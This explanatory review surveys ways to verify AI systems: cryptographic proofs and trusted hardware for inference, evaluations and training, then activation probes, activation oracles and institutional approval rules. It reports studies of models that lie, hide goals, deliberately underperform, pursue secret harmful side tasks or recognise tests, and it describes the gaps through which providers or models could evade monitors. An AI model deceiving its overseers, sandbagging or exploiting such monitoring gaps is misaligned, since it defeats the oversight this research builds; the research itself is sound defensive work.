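The first systems of this kind for language models date from 2024. ZKML took about an hour to produce a proof for GPT-2, and zkLLM produced proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) then reduced the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) covers DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but reports times only for separate components.

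| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | 32-thread CPU | About 1 hour | – | One pass through the model |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | A100 GPU | 803 s | – | One pass through the model |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 32-thread CPU | About 22 s | – | One pass through the model |
| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | Desktop CPU | 204,138 s | 32–36 KB | One matrix product for 24 tokens |
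| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 Small | GPU | About 14 min (projected) | 83 KB | One pass through the model |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | A sequence of 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | One H100 GPU | About 9 s in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | A window of 1,024 tokens |

None of these times is for a single token. FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average based on its speed of 110 tokens per second, and *Maverick* cites 58.8 seconds for a proof produced on its own. FlashProve is fast for such a large model partly because each token uses only about 16 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. Its time per token for each parameter in use is about the same as that of Solberg's system on Qwen2.5-32B.

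Two other systems show how widely speeds vary. According to Infobae, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it has not published its code.

Checking a proof takes relatively little computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking a FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, and Solberg reports 19 seconds for the proof in the table. With FlashProve, producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model; Solberg's figure is 41 to 50 times. Solberg reports that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents.

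Providers might therefore prove only a sample of their answers, which is one of the uses Wang suggests for NanoZK. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for 1% of answers, and an auditor demands proofs for 300 answers chosen at random, the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching it. The provider must record every answer before it learns which ones the auditor will choose.

### Would a 2,000-token answer take weeks?

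Karvonen and colleagues call cryptographic proofs impractical and cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days of commitment and 18 days of proving. These figures are zkLLM's times multiplied by 2,000. zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass.

The provider commits to the model's weights only once, because they stay the same from token to token. A single pass can also cover a whole answer. The model has to write one token at a time, but once the text exists, it can process all the tokens together and compute what it would have predicted at each position. Karvonen and colleagues use this shortcut in their method.

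Solberg's figures confirm that zkLLM's 803 seconds covered a long sequence. Solberg reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM. The times in the table give a factor of about 43, within that range, if zkLLM's pass covered 2,048 tokens, but nearly 90,000 if it covered only one. A 2,000-token answer would therefore have taken zkLLM about 13 minutes to prove, after 16 minutes of preparation that the provider does only once per model.

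However, the number of tokens checked does matter for FlashProve. By default, it processes a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the next token. Proving 500 tokens of an answer this way could take 500 windows, or well over an hour on one GPU. An optional setting checks every token of the answer in one proof at about the same speed, but it also accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice.

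### Cheaper checks and what they add to the trusted base

Cryptographic proofs require trust in the hash function, the commitment and the program that verifies the proof. FlashProve's developers reduced the trust needed in the verifier by writing a slow version in Lean and proving its protocol sound. The fast C++ verifier for everyday use produced the same results on every test proof, but nobody has proved it correct. Help Net Security reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

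Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, instead has the verifier run the model again. In many services, the software adds random noise to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed that generated the noise, it can predict nearly every choice. Rounding differences between machines sometimes change which token has the highest total, so the verifier calculates how far the provider's token falls below its own top choice. If the verifier's top token totals 7.31, a provider's token at 7.30 probably reflects rounding, while one at 4.20 is suspicious.

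Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A small change in how randomly the model picks its tokens was harder to detect when the honest providers used different types of GPU.

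This check adds no overhead for the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the prompt and the seed. For a closed model, that means trusting an auditor with all three. The trusted base also includes the auditor's copy of the software and the examples of honest behaviour used to set the threshold.

Activation fingerprints are short summaries of a model's internal numbers, which the provider sends with its answer. A verifier with the model's weights processes the same text and compares the results. Karvonen and colleagues' version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. Another scheme, *TOPLOC*, detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with 100% accuracy, according to its developers, but Karvonen and colleagues say that its threshold misses small deviations such as compression.

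A more basic weakness of fingerprints is that they show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest provider can write any text it likes, run the genuine model over it and send the resulting fingerprint. A verifier that relies on fingerprints alone must therefore trust the provider to have chosen the tokens honestly.

Song's FlashProve-Next combines cryptographic proofs with spot checks. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and proves only a random sample of its parts. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these thresholds to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, which usually affects the whole answer. They protect much less against an attacker who inserts one malicious line into a long program. Reducing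 the threshold to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples, and a single malicious line could still go undetected.

Trusted hardware avoids most of the extra computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. A protected area of the processor hashes the software, the weights and the instructions loaded into it.
2. The processor signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
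3. An outside verifier compares the signed hashes with a published list of approved ones.

The trusted base now includes the manufacturer's keys, the processor's built-in software, all the approved code and the list itself. It also includes the assumption that nobody has tampered with the chip. Song adds that the chip must resist side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Both assumptions matter more here than in most uses of such hardware, because the provider under suspicion may keep the machine in its own building.

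One practical advantage of these alternatives is that they can check the floating-point calculations that services run, while most cryptographic systems prove the calculations of a whole-number version of the model.

### Proofs about evaluations and training

To show that an evaluation applies to a service, a provider needs to prove both that a committed model achieved a certain score and that the same model produced a given answer. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call the first verifiable testing and the second verifiable inference. They also describe verifiable training, which proves that the weights came from a declared procedure and dataset.

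Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a protocol for testing in which the order of the steps does much of the work:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and a passing range. For a safety check, the measure could be how much probability the model gives to a set of written refusals.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on them.

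The developer commits before seeing the texts, so it cannot tune the model to pass. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up timings of separate operations on artificial data to get these figures, so a complete proof may take longer.

The proof would establish the score beyond reasonable doubt, but the score is only modest evidence of safety. A model can give high probability to a refusal the auditor wrote and still comply when a user phrases the request differently. The auditor also needs fresh texts for each new version of the model, because the developer has seen the old ones.

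In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use trusted hardware for the same purpose. The hardware runs the auditor's tests on the provider's model inside a protected area, so neither party sees the other's material. It then signs the results, and users can later check that they are using the model that was tested. A prototype on Amazon's cloud cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU.

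Proofs of training take much more computation because they have to cover every update to the weights. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one update of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 10,000 updates would take 102 days to prove. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce the work by proving only a popular form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They tested the method on Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

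A proof of training could support a developer's claim that it used only an approved dataset. It would not show that the dataset was harmless, because a developer who committed to poisoned data could produce a valid proof of having trained on it.

Training often involves a reward model, which scores another model's answers. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove such scores for reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in 50 to 206 seconds. They found that an ordinary proof of inference stayed valid when they attached it to the wrong request or the wrong version of the service, so a dishonest provider could reuse one answer's good score for another. In their system, the verifier also checks the request and the service version, and it rejected every substitution they tried.

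The proof does not cover the conversion of text into the network's first layer of numbers, so an auditor has to check separately that the model scored the right text. Liao and colleagues also do not claim that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety monitoring, using trusted hardware instead of proofs. A monitor model judges whether an answer leaks private data, and the hardware signs the verdict together with a record of the answer and the monitor's identity. This prevents the provider from attaching a favourable verdict to a different answer, or claiming that a lenient monitor's verdict came from a strict one. The hardware does not check whether the verdict is correct, so the signature is still valid if the monitor misses a leak.

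## Reading a model's internal activations with probes

A monitor that reads only a model's answers cannot distinguish a lie from an identical true answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two language models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one had learned that goal in training, so only its denial was false. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe on their activations distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

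A probe can read information in a model's activations even when the model writes something different. It also adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But a probe's score is only statistical evidence.

### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, researchers collect labelled examples, such as answers they know to be honest or deceptive. They run each example through the model and record the activations h at a chosen layer, often near the middle. For a single token, h is a list of several thousand numbers. The probe then computes

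score = σ(w · h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total, including b, into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, until deceptive examples score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. After training, the probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

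*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes an even simpler method, which subtracts the average honest activations from the average deceptive ones and uses the difference as w. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which average (1, 0) for honest answers and (3, 1) for deceptive ones. Then w is (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages is (2, 0.5), where w · h is 4.5, so setting b to −4.5 gives that point a score of 0.5. A new answer with activations (2.5, 1) scores σ(6 − 4.5) = 0.82, and one with activations (1, 0.5) scores σ(2.5 − 4.5) = 0.12.

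The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. Training finds the direction that best separates the two groups of examples, whether or not that direction represents deception. If the deceptive answers also happen to be longer, the probe may learn to detect length.

### From single tokens to long conversations

A model produces one list of activations for every token in a conversation, so a probe has to pool many readings into one score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that the method of pooling matters a lot. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes Google now runs in its public service.

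Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, and w · h + b is 5 for the ten tokens of a harmful request and −1 for all the others. The average is −0.9994, so the prompt looks harmless. The maximum is 5, which reveals the request. However, a long enough harmless prompt will probably also contain a token with a high value, so using the maximum can cause false alarms.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes this weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then takes the highest one. A short harmful passage can still trigger the probe, but a single odd token has less influence.

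| Method, tested on very long prompts | Attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum after training | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe with windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts, while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

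The windowed probe did worse in other tests. When harmful intent emerged over several turns of a conversation, it missed 26.3% of attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the classifiers was reliable against users who deliberately disguised their requests. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the text.

### When almost every conversation is harmless

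Most studies of probes report AUROC. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair of good and bad examples in the wrong order.

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. Suppose 1% of honest answers score higher than every lie, and the other 99% score lower than every lie. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a lie also flags that 1% of honest answers.

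A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it can be far too high when bad conversations are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a probe detects 90% of bad conversations and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Now add a more expensive second check, perhaps a language model, that reads only the conversations that triggered the probe and has the same error rates on them. In a million conversations, the numbers are:

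| | Bad conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Probe raises an alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| Second check confirms the alarm | 81 | 100 |

With the probe alone, 90 of 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. After the second check, 81 of 181 alarms are real, or 45%, and the expensive model has processed only about 1% of the conversations, but the system now misses 19 bad conversations instead of 10.

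The 45% figure depends on an optimistic assumption. The harmless conversations that trigger a probe are unusual, and many could also mislead a language model, such as questions from security professionals. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of these harmless conversations, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 4% of the final alarms would be real.

Kramár and colleagues built a system that accepts the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. When choosing the thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

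### Probes for deception

Experts can label a request for malware by reading it, but deception is harder to label because the text may not show whether the model had different information. In the best-known early study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B factual statements with an instruction to either be honest or deceive, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions.

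They then tested the probe on other kinds of deception. In one scenario, the model plays a stock trader that has acted on an illegal tip and has to report to its manager. In others, it acts out a deceptive role or deliberately underperforms on a test. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later repeated the work and found a mistake in how the original code set the threshold (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026, *Did you lie?*). The threshold was supposed to produce false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies. The probe scored a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code chose the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%. AUROC could not have revealed the mistake because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

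Cooney and colleagues also tested whether such detectors work on models that learned to lie in training, without being told to in the prompt. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some assume the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, and others invent citations or deliberately fail at mathematics. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

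| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the 2025 design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The older design's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but a threshold that suited ordinary replies was almost useless. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, though the comparison was partly unfair because the researchers had kept only lies visible in the reasoning. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools, but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

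Hollinsworth and colleagues are more optimistic. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that read six layers and many tokens at once. To check an answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", insert first "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and compare the probe's two scores. The model doesn't generate either reply, so it can't lie in response to the question.

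They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where a software agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The probes' best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger for one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In that test, the best probe's detection rate for steps from the first harmful one onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The probes were still improving with more training data when the researchers ran out of it.

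Conditions in these tests were easier than in real use. The prompt told the agents to pursue the harmful task, and the researchers set each detector's threshold on the same episodes they used to measure its performance. In another set of long tasks, vague questions caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked directly about "a hidden side task", which an operator would not normally know to ask about.

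The same study included eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that fails at mathematics. These results are much better than those in the earlier study, perhaps because the dataset and probes were larger. But a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie, did equally well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe.

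### When the information is present but the probe fails

A probe that stops working on a new kind of deception might suggest that the model has hidden or lost the information. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the fault may be in how researchers fitted the probe. In this experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and training rewards it for telling the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival:

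| Listener | Secret number | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher fits a probe for the secret number using only conversations with allies, the secret and the rewarded answer are the same in every example, so the data cannot determine which one the probe tracks. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the rewarded answer gets the secret wrong every time.

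The model, a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, lied in every test conversation with a rival. Probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 in these test conversations, while probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The activations therefore still contained information about the secret that a linear probe could read. The probe fitted on allies failed because it detected the rewarded answer instead. Its AUROC of 0.006 for the secret is equivalent to a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.994 for the rewarded answer.

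Ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem. In a related test with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified every new ally conversation correctly, but on rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which are not available for a model that nobody has caught lying. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two explanations. Because the prompt stated the secret number, the probe may have read only a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this by making the model work out the number from the lengths of two queues. The probe was no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which suggests that it was reading a result the model had computed. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version of the game.

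Existing probes have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work on cases where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. One case asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the instruction about brackets, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions will score the false one higher. In other tests, truth conflicts with how likely the model is to give an answer, or with the beliefs of a character it is playing.

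Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe passed all of them after training on elementary facts and on cases where the instruction and the truth conflict. As in Jayabahu's experiment, the solution was to include examples for which the competing explanations predict different results.

Finding the right direction without such examples is difficult. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive role-play and tested it on deliberate underperformance, where its AUROC was only 0.606. A probe trained on examples of underperformance reached 0.869, so the activations did contain information that could be used to detect it.

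They then limited the role-play probe to about 14 directions, which they chose using labelled examples of underperformance. This raised its AUROC to 0.832. When a language model chose the directions without those labels, from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the AUROC was 0.662. The same method worked much better on the stock trader's reports, where it raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881.

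A probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of deception in its training data. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told when a scenario gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98.0% accurate on instructed ones, but probes trained on instructed lies were 89.3% accurate on spontaneous ones. This is a problem for developers, because instructed lies are much easier to collect. Training pressure can also make probes unreliable, so developers need to retest them on each new version of a model.

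### What counts as a lie

All of these results depend on correctly labelled examples. Most of the studies define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, but nobody can directly check what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to show that a detector works on the most dangerous kind of deception.

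One difficulty is that an animal or a model can mislead without planning to. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has worked before. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make them believe anything. A detector that works on such a model may not work on one that lies strategically.

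Role-play can also make it hard to label replies as deceptive. In one widely used test, the model plays a guard who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and expression in its reply, as in a novel. A probe trained with this reply labelled as deceptive may learn to recognise fiction rather than deception.

Instructions may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere, at least in that conversation.

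Hollinsworth and colleagues narrow the problem by accepting three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The fact may appear in the conversation, for example in the result of a tool call. The model may consistently give the true answer once the researchers remove a pressure to lie. Or the model may have needed to absorb the fact to succeed in training. The researchers' training data relies mainly on facts in the conversation, which give the clearest labels. Removing a pressure is less conclusive, because the pressure may have changed the belief.

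Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of a model's belief in how it performed unrelated tasks. They took a model trained to assume that its user is a woman and asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine "allée", although it denied knowing the user's gender when they asked directly. This is good evidence that the model held the belief, but the approach is somewhat circular because establishing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore include only lies that some method already exposes.

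Even with full knowledge of a model, researchers may disagree about whether to label a statement a lie. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant, and because the falsehood can harm users whatever its cause. Someone interested in strategic deception might label the same sentence harmless acting.

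Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. Their probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free service. They suggest that the version of the model that serves free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, which were wrongly labeled as lies. But these results can't rule out that the probe failed.

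Labels can also be wrong because the reference answers are wrong. An automated review by Cooney and colleagues covered a published dataset of supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B, and it flagged the answer marked as correct as wrong in 34% of the examples labelled as lies.

### Detecting a direction and changing behaviour

A successful probe shows that activations along the direction w correlate with the label, but not that the model uses that direction to produce its output. Changing the activations along w may therefore leave the output unchanged.

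To test whether a direction plays a causal role, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing and see whether the model's answers change. Jayabahu did this with the direction that the probe had used to read the secret number perfectly. Even large changes along it had almost no effect on the lying in the Gemma model, making at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful.

Luikham found directions that did affect behaviour. Subtracting one of them from the activations turned about 97% of Llama's spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with an average of 35% for random directions, although the number of scenarios was small. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. But a probe for spontaneous lies at that position was only 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. Probes worked best on the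 tokens of the answer instead.

A monitor can raise useful alarms from a correlation alone, as long as the correlation holds. Causal evidence would give some reason to expect it to hold, and would matter even more for correcting the model, which is a separate problem from detecting the error. A probe also depends on what the model represents, which limits its independence as a verifier. If the model represents a false claim as true, even a perfect lie detector will raise no alarm when the model states it.

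### Models that describe activations in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received and predictions of the text before or after a passage.

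The oracles were tested on models with secrets, including some that give hints about a word in a guessing game but never say it. From the activations alone, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. That is a large improvement, but an auditor would still get a wrong answer about four times in five.

It can also be hard to tell when an oracle is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

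Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tests the explanation by trying to reconstruct the activation from it alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Anthropic used the method to look for signs that its Claude models recognised tests without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the explanations showed such signs. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular programming benchmark and below 1% for real conversations. A good test result is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.

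The company also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation and had auditors try to identify it. When auditors could not see the data that had created the motivation, those who used the explanations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, and those with other tools succeeded in less than 3%.

A good reconstruction shows that an explanation carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true. One explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning would be much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. Describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so monitoring long conversations token by token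 would require too much computation.

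## Leaving the decision to deploy to institutions

Even with a complete and accurate account of a model's activations, a hospital deciding whether to use the model to pick out urgent messages from patients would still need to know how often the model errs on the hospital's own patients and who would notice if the errors increased. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that authorities should approve a specific use of an AI system based on evidence that others can check, whether or not anyone understands the model's inner workings.

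They agree that looking inside a model can reveal failures that tests miss. The fallacy in their title is to let this insight decide whether a model should be deployed. Anyone can check a formal proof, even if nobody understands the model that wrote it. A well-understood model may still be unfit for use if nobody is monitoring it.

### Why approve a use and not a model

A model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Approving or banning the model for all tasks would have been a mistake.

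They therefore attach approval to a deployment, which has a defined purpose and a named organisation responsible for it. If a hospital builds a freely downloadable model into its triage, the hospital has to verify that use. A bank that wants to assess loans with the same model has to verify its own use separately.

Their other argument is a comparison with human experts. Medical authorities rely on examinations, supervised practice and records of outcomes to decide whether a surgeon may operate, without requiring a theory of how the surgeon's brain works, and they can withdraw the licence.

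### Three classes of verifier

Konrad and colleagues use the word "verifier" more broadly than most engineers do. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and cryptographic checks, give decisive answers within a formal system. Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give probabilistic evidence from observation. Software test suites are also empirical verifiers, because they never cover every case. Social-normative verifiers are the procedures institutions use to make decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities, for example in credit, hiring and criminal justice.

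Some uses have no plausible verifier of any class. In those cases, the proposal bars the system from making consequential decisions alone, but still allows it to advise a named person who makes them.

### Five properties out of six

A deployment must have six properties, each of which scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hospital applies to use a model for triage with the following evidence:

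| Property | What it requires | The hospital's evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain scope | Real use stays within the approved task | Logs show that 98% of messages are of the approved kind | 1 |
| Independent checkability | Others can check the outputs | A university compared them with doctors' judgements | 1 |
| Monitoring | Someone would detect new failures after release | None | 0 |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible | The medical director | 1 |
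| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Patients can ask a nurse to review the decision | 1 |
| Revocation | Set triggers lead to restriction or withdrawal | The director must switch the model off if it misses over 5% of urgent messages | 1 |

If v₁ to v₆ are the scores and w₁ to w₆ are weights that add up to 1, the two ways of combining them are:

- weighted average = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₆v₆
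- minimum = the smallest of v₁, …, v₆

With equal weights the average is 5/6, or about 0.83, so a regulator with a pass mark of 0.8 would approve the model. The minimum is 0, so the regulator would refuse it under the rule Konrad and colleagues propose.

The minimum is a better score than the average here, because the average counted the revocation procedure in full even though it could not work without monitoring. Suppose the model missed 4% of urgent messages in the university's study, and the hospital later redesigns its message form, which raises the figure to 12%. With 500 urgent messages a month, the model now misses 60 instead of 20. The director should switch it off, but nobody is counting the missed messages, so nobody knows that the trigger has been reached.

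A regulator could get the same result as taking the minimum score by averaging the scores and setting the pass mark at 1. The disagreement is over whether strength in one property can make up for the absence of another, and Konrad and colleagues say it can't for high-stakes uses. They also want the full list of scores published, because the minimum is 0 whether a deployment lacks one property or all six. If a deployment has all six, an authority may consider it but doesn't have to approve it.

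The rule still leaves a lot to judgement, such as whether reviewing ten messages a year counts as monitoring. It also doesn't account for what would happen without the model. If patients would otherwise wait two days for anyone to read their messages, refusing the model could do more harm than approving it. In this example, adequate monitoring would take little work, since a nurse could review a random sample of messages every week.

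Existing regulation would do badly under this rule. New York City, for instance, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but a rejected applicant has no meaningful way to appeal. In what they call an illustration, Konrad and colleagues rate five sectors as high, medium or low on each property, and give every sector at least one low rating. Medicine and credit are low on monitoring, employment on revocation, and autonomous systems on contestability. Criminal justice is low on four of the six properties.

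### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues argue that insight into a model is not enough, citing a 53-point gap between what a clinical model represented internally and what it did. The figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability*, in which Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, or 45.1%, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, a difference of 53.1 points.

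This subtracts one kind of measure from another. The 45.1% is the share of hazards caught, whereas AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases. A fairer comparison uses the share of hazards the probe caught. It classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of 144, or about 90%, so the gap is still at least 44 points.

The figure for the model's replies is a bigger problem. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt told the model it was advising a care coordinator, so it often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program did not count. With a refined program, the model caught 105 of the 144 hazards, or 72.9%. Basu and colleagues report that their gap then falls to 25 points. Measured by the share of hazards caught, the gap is between 17 and 27 points.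 Konrad and colleagues mention only the original 53-point gap.

It is also unclear how much the probe reveals about what the model "knew". Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, before most of the model's processing, so the probe may rely largely on how the cases were worded. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would still separate hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of about 0.83.

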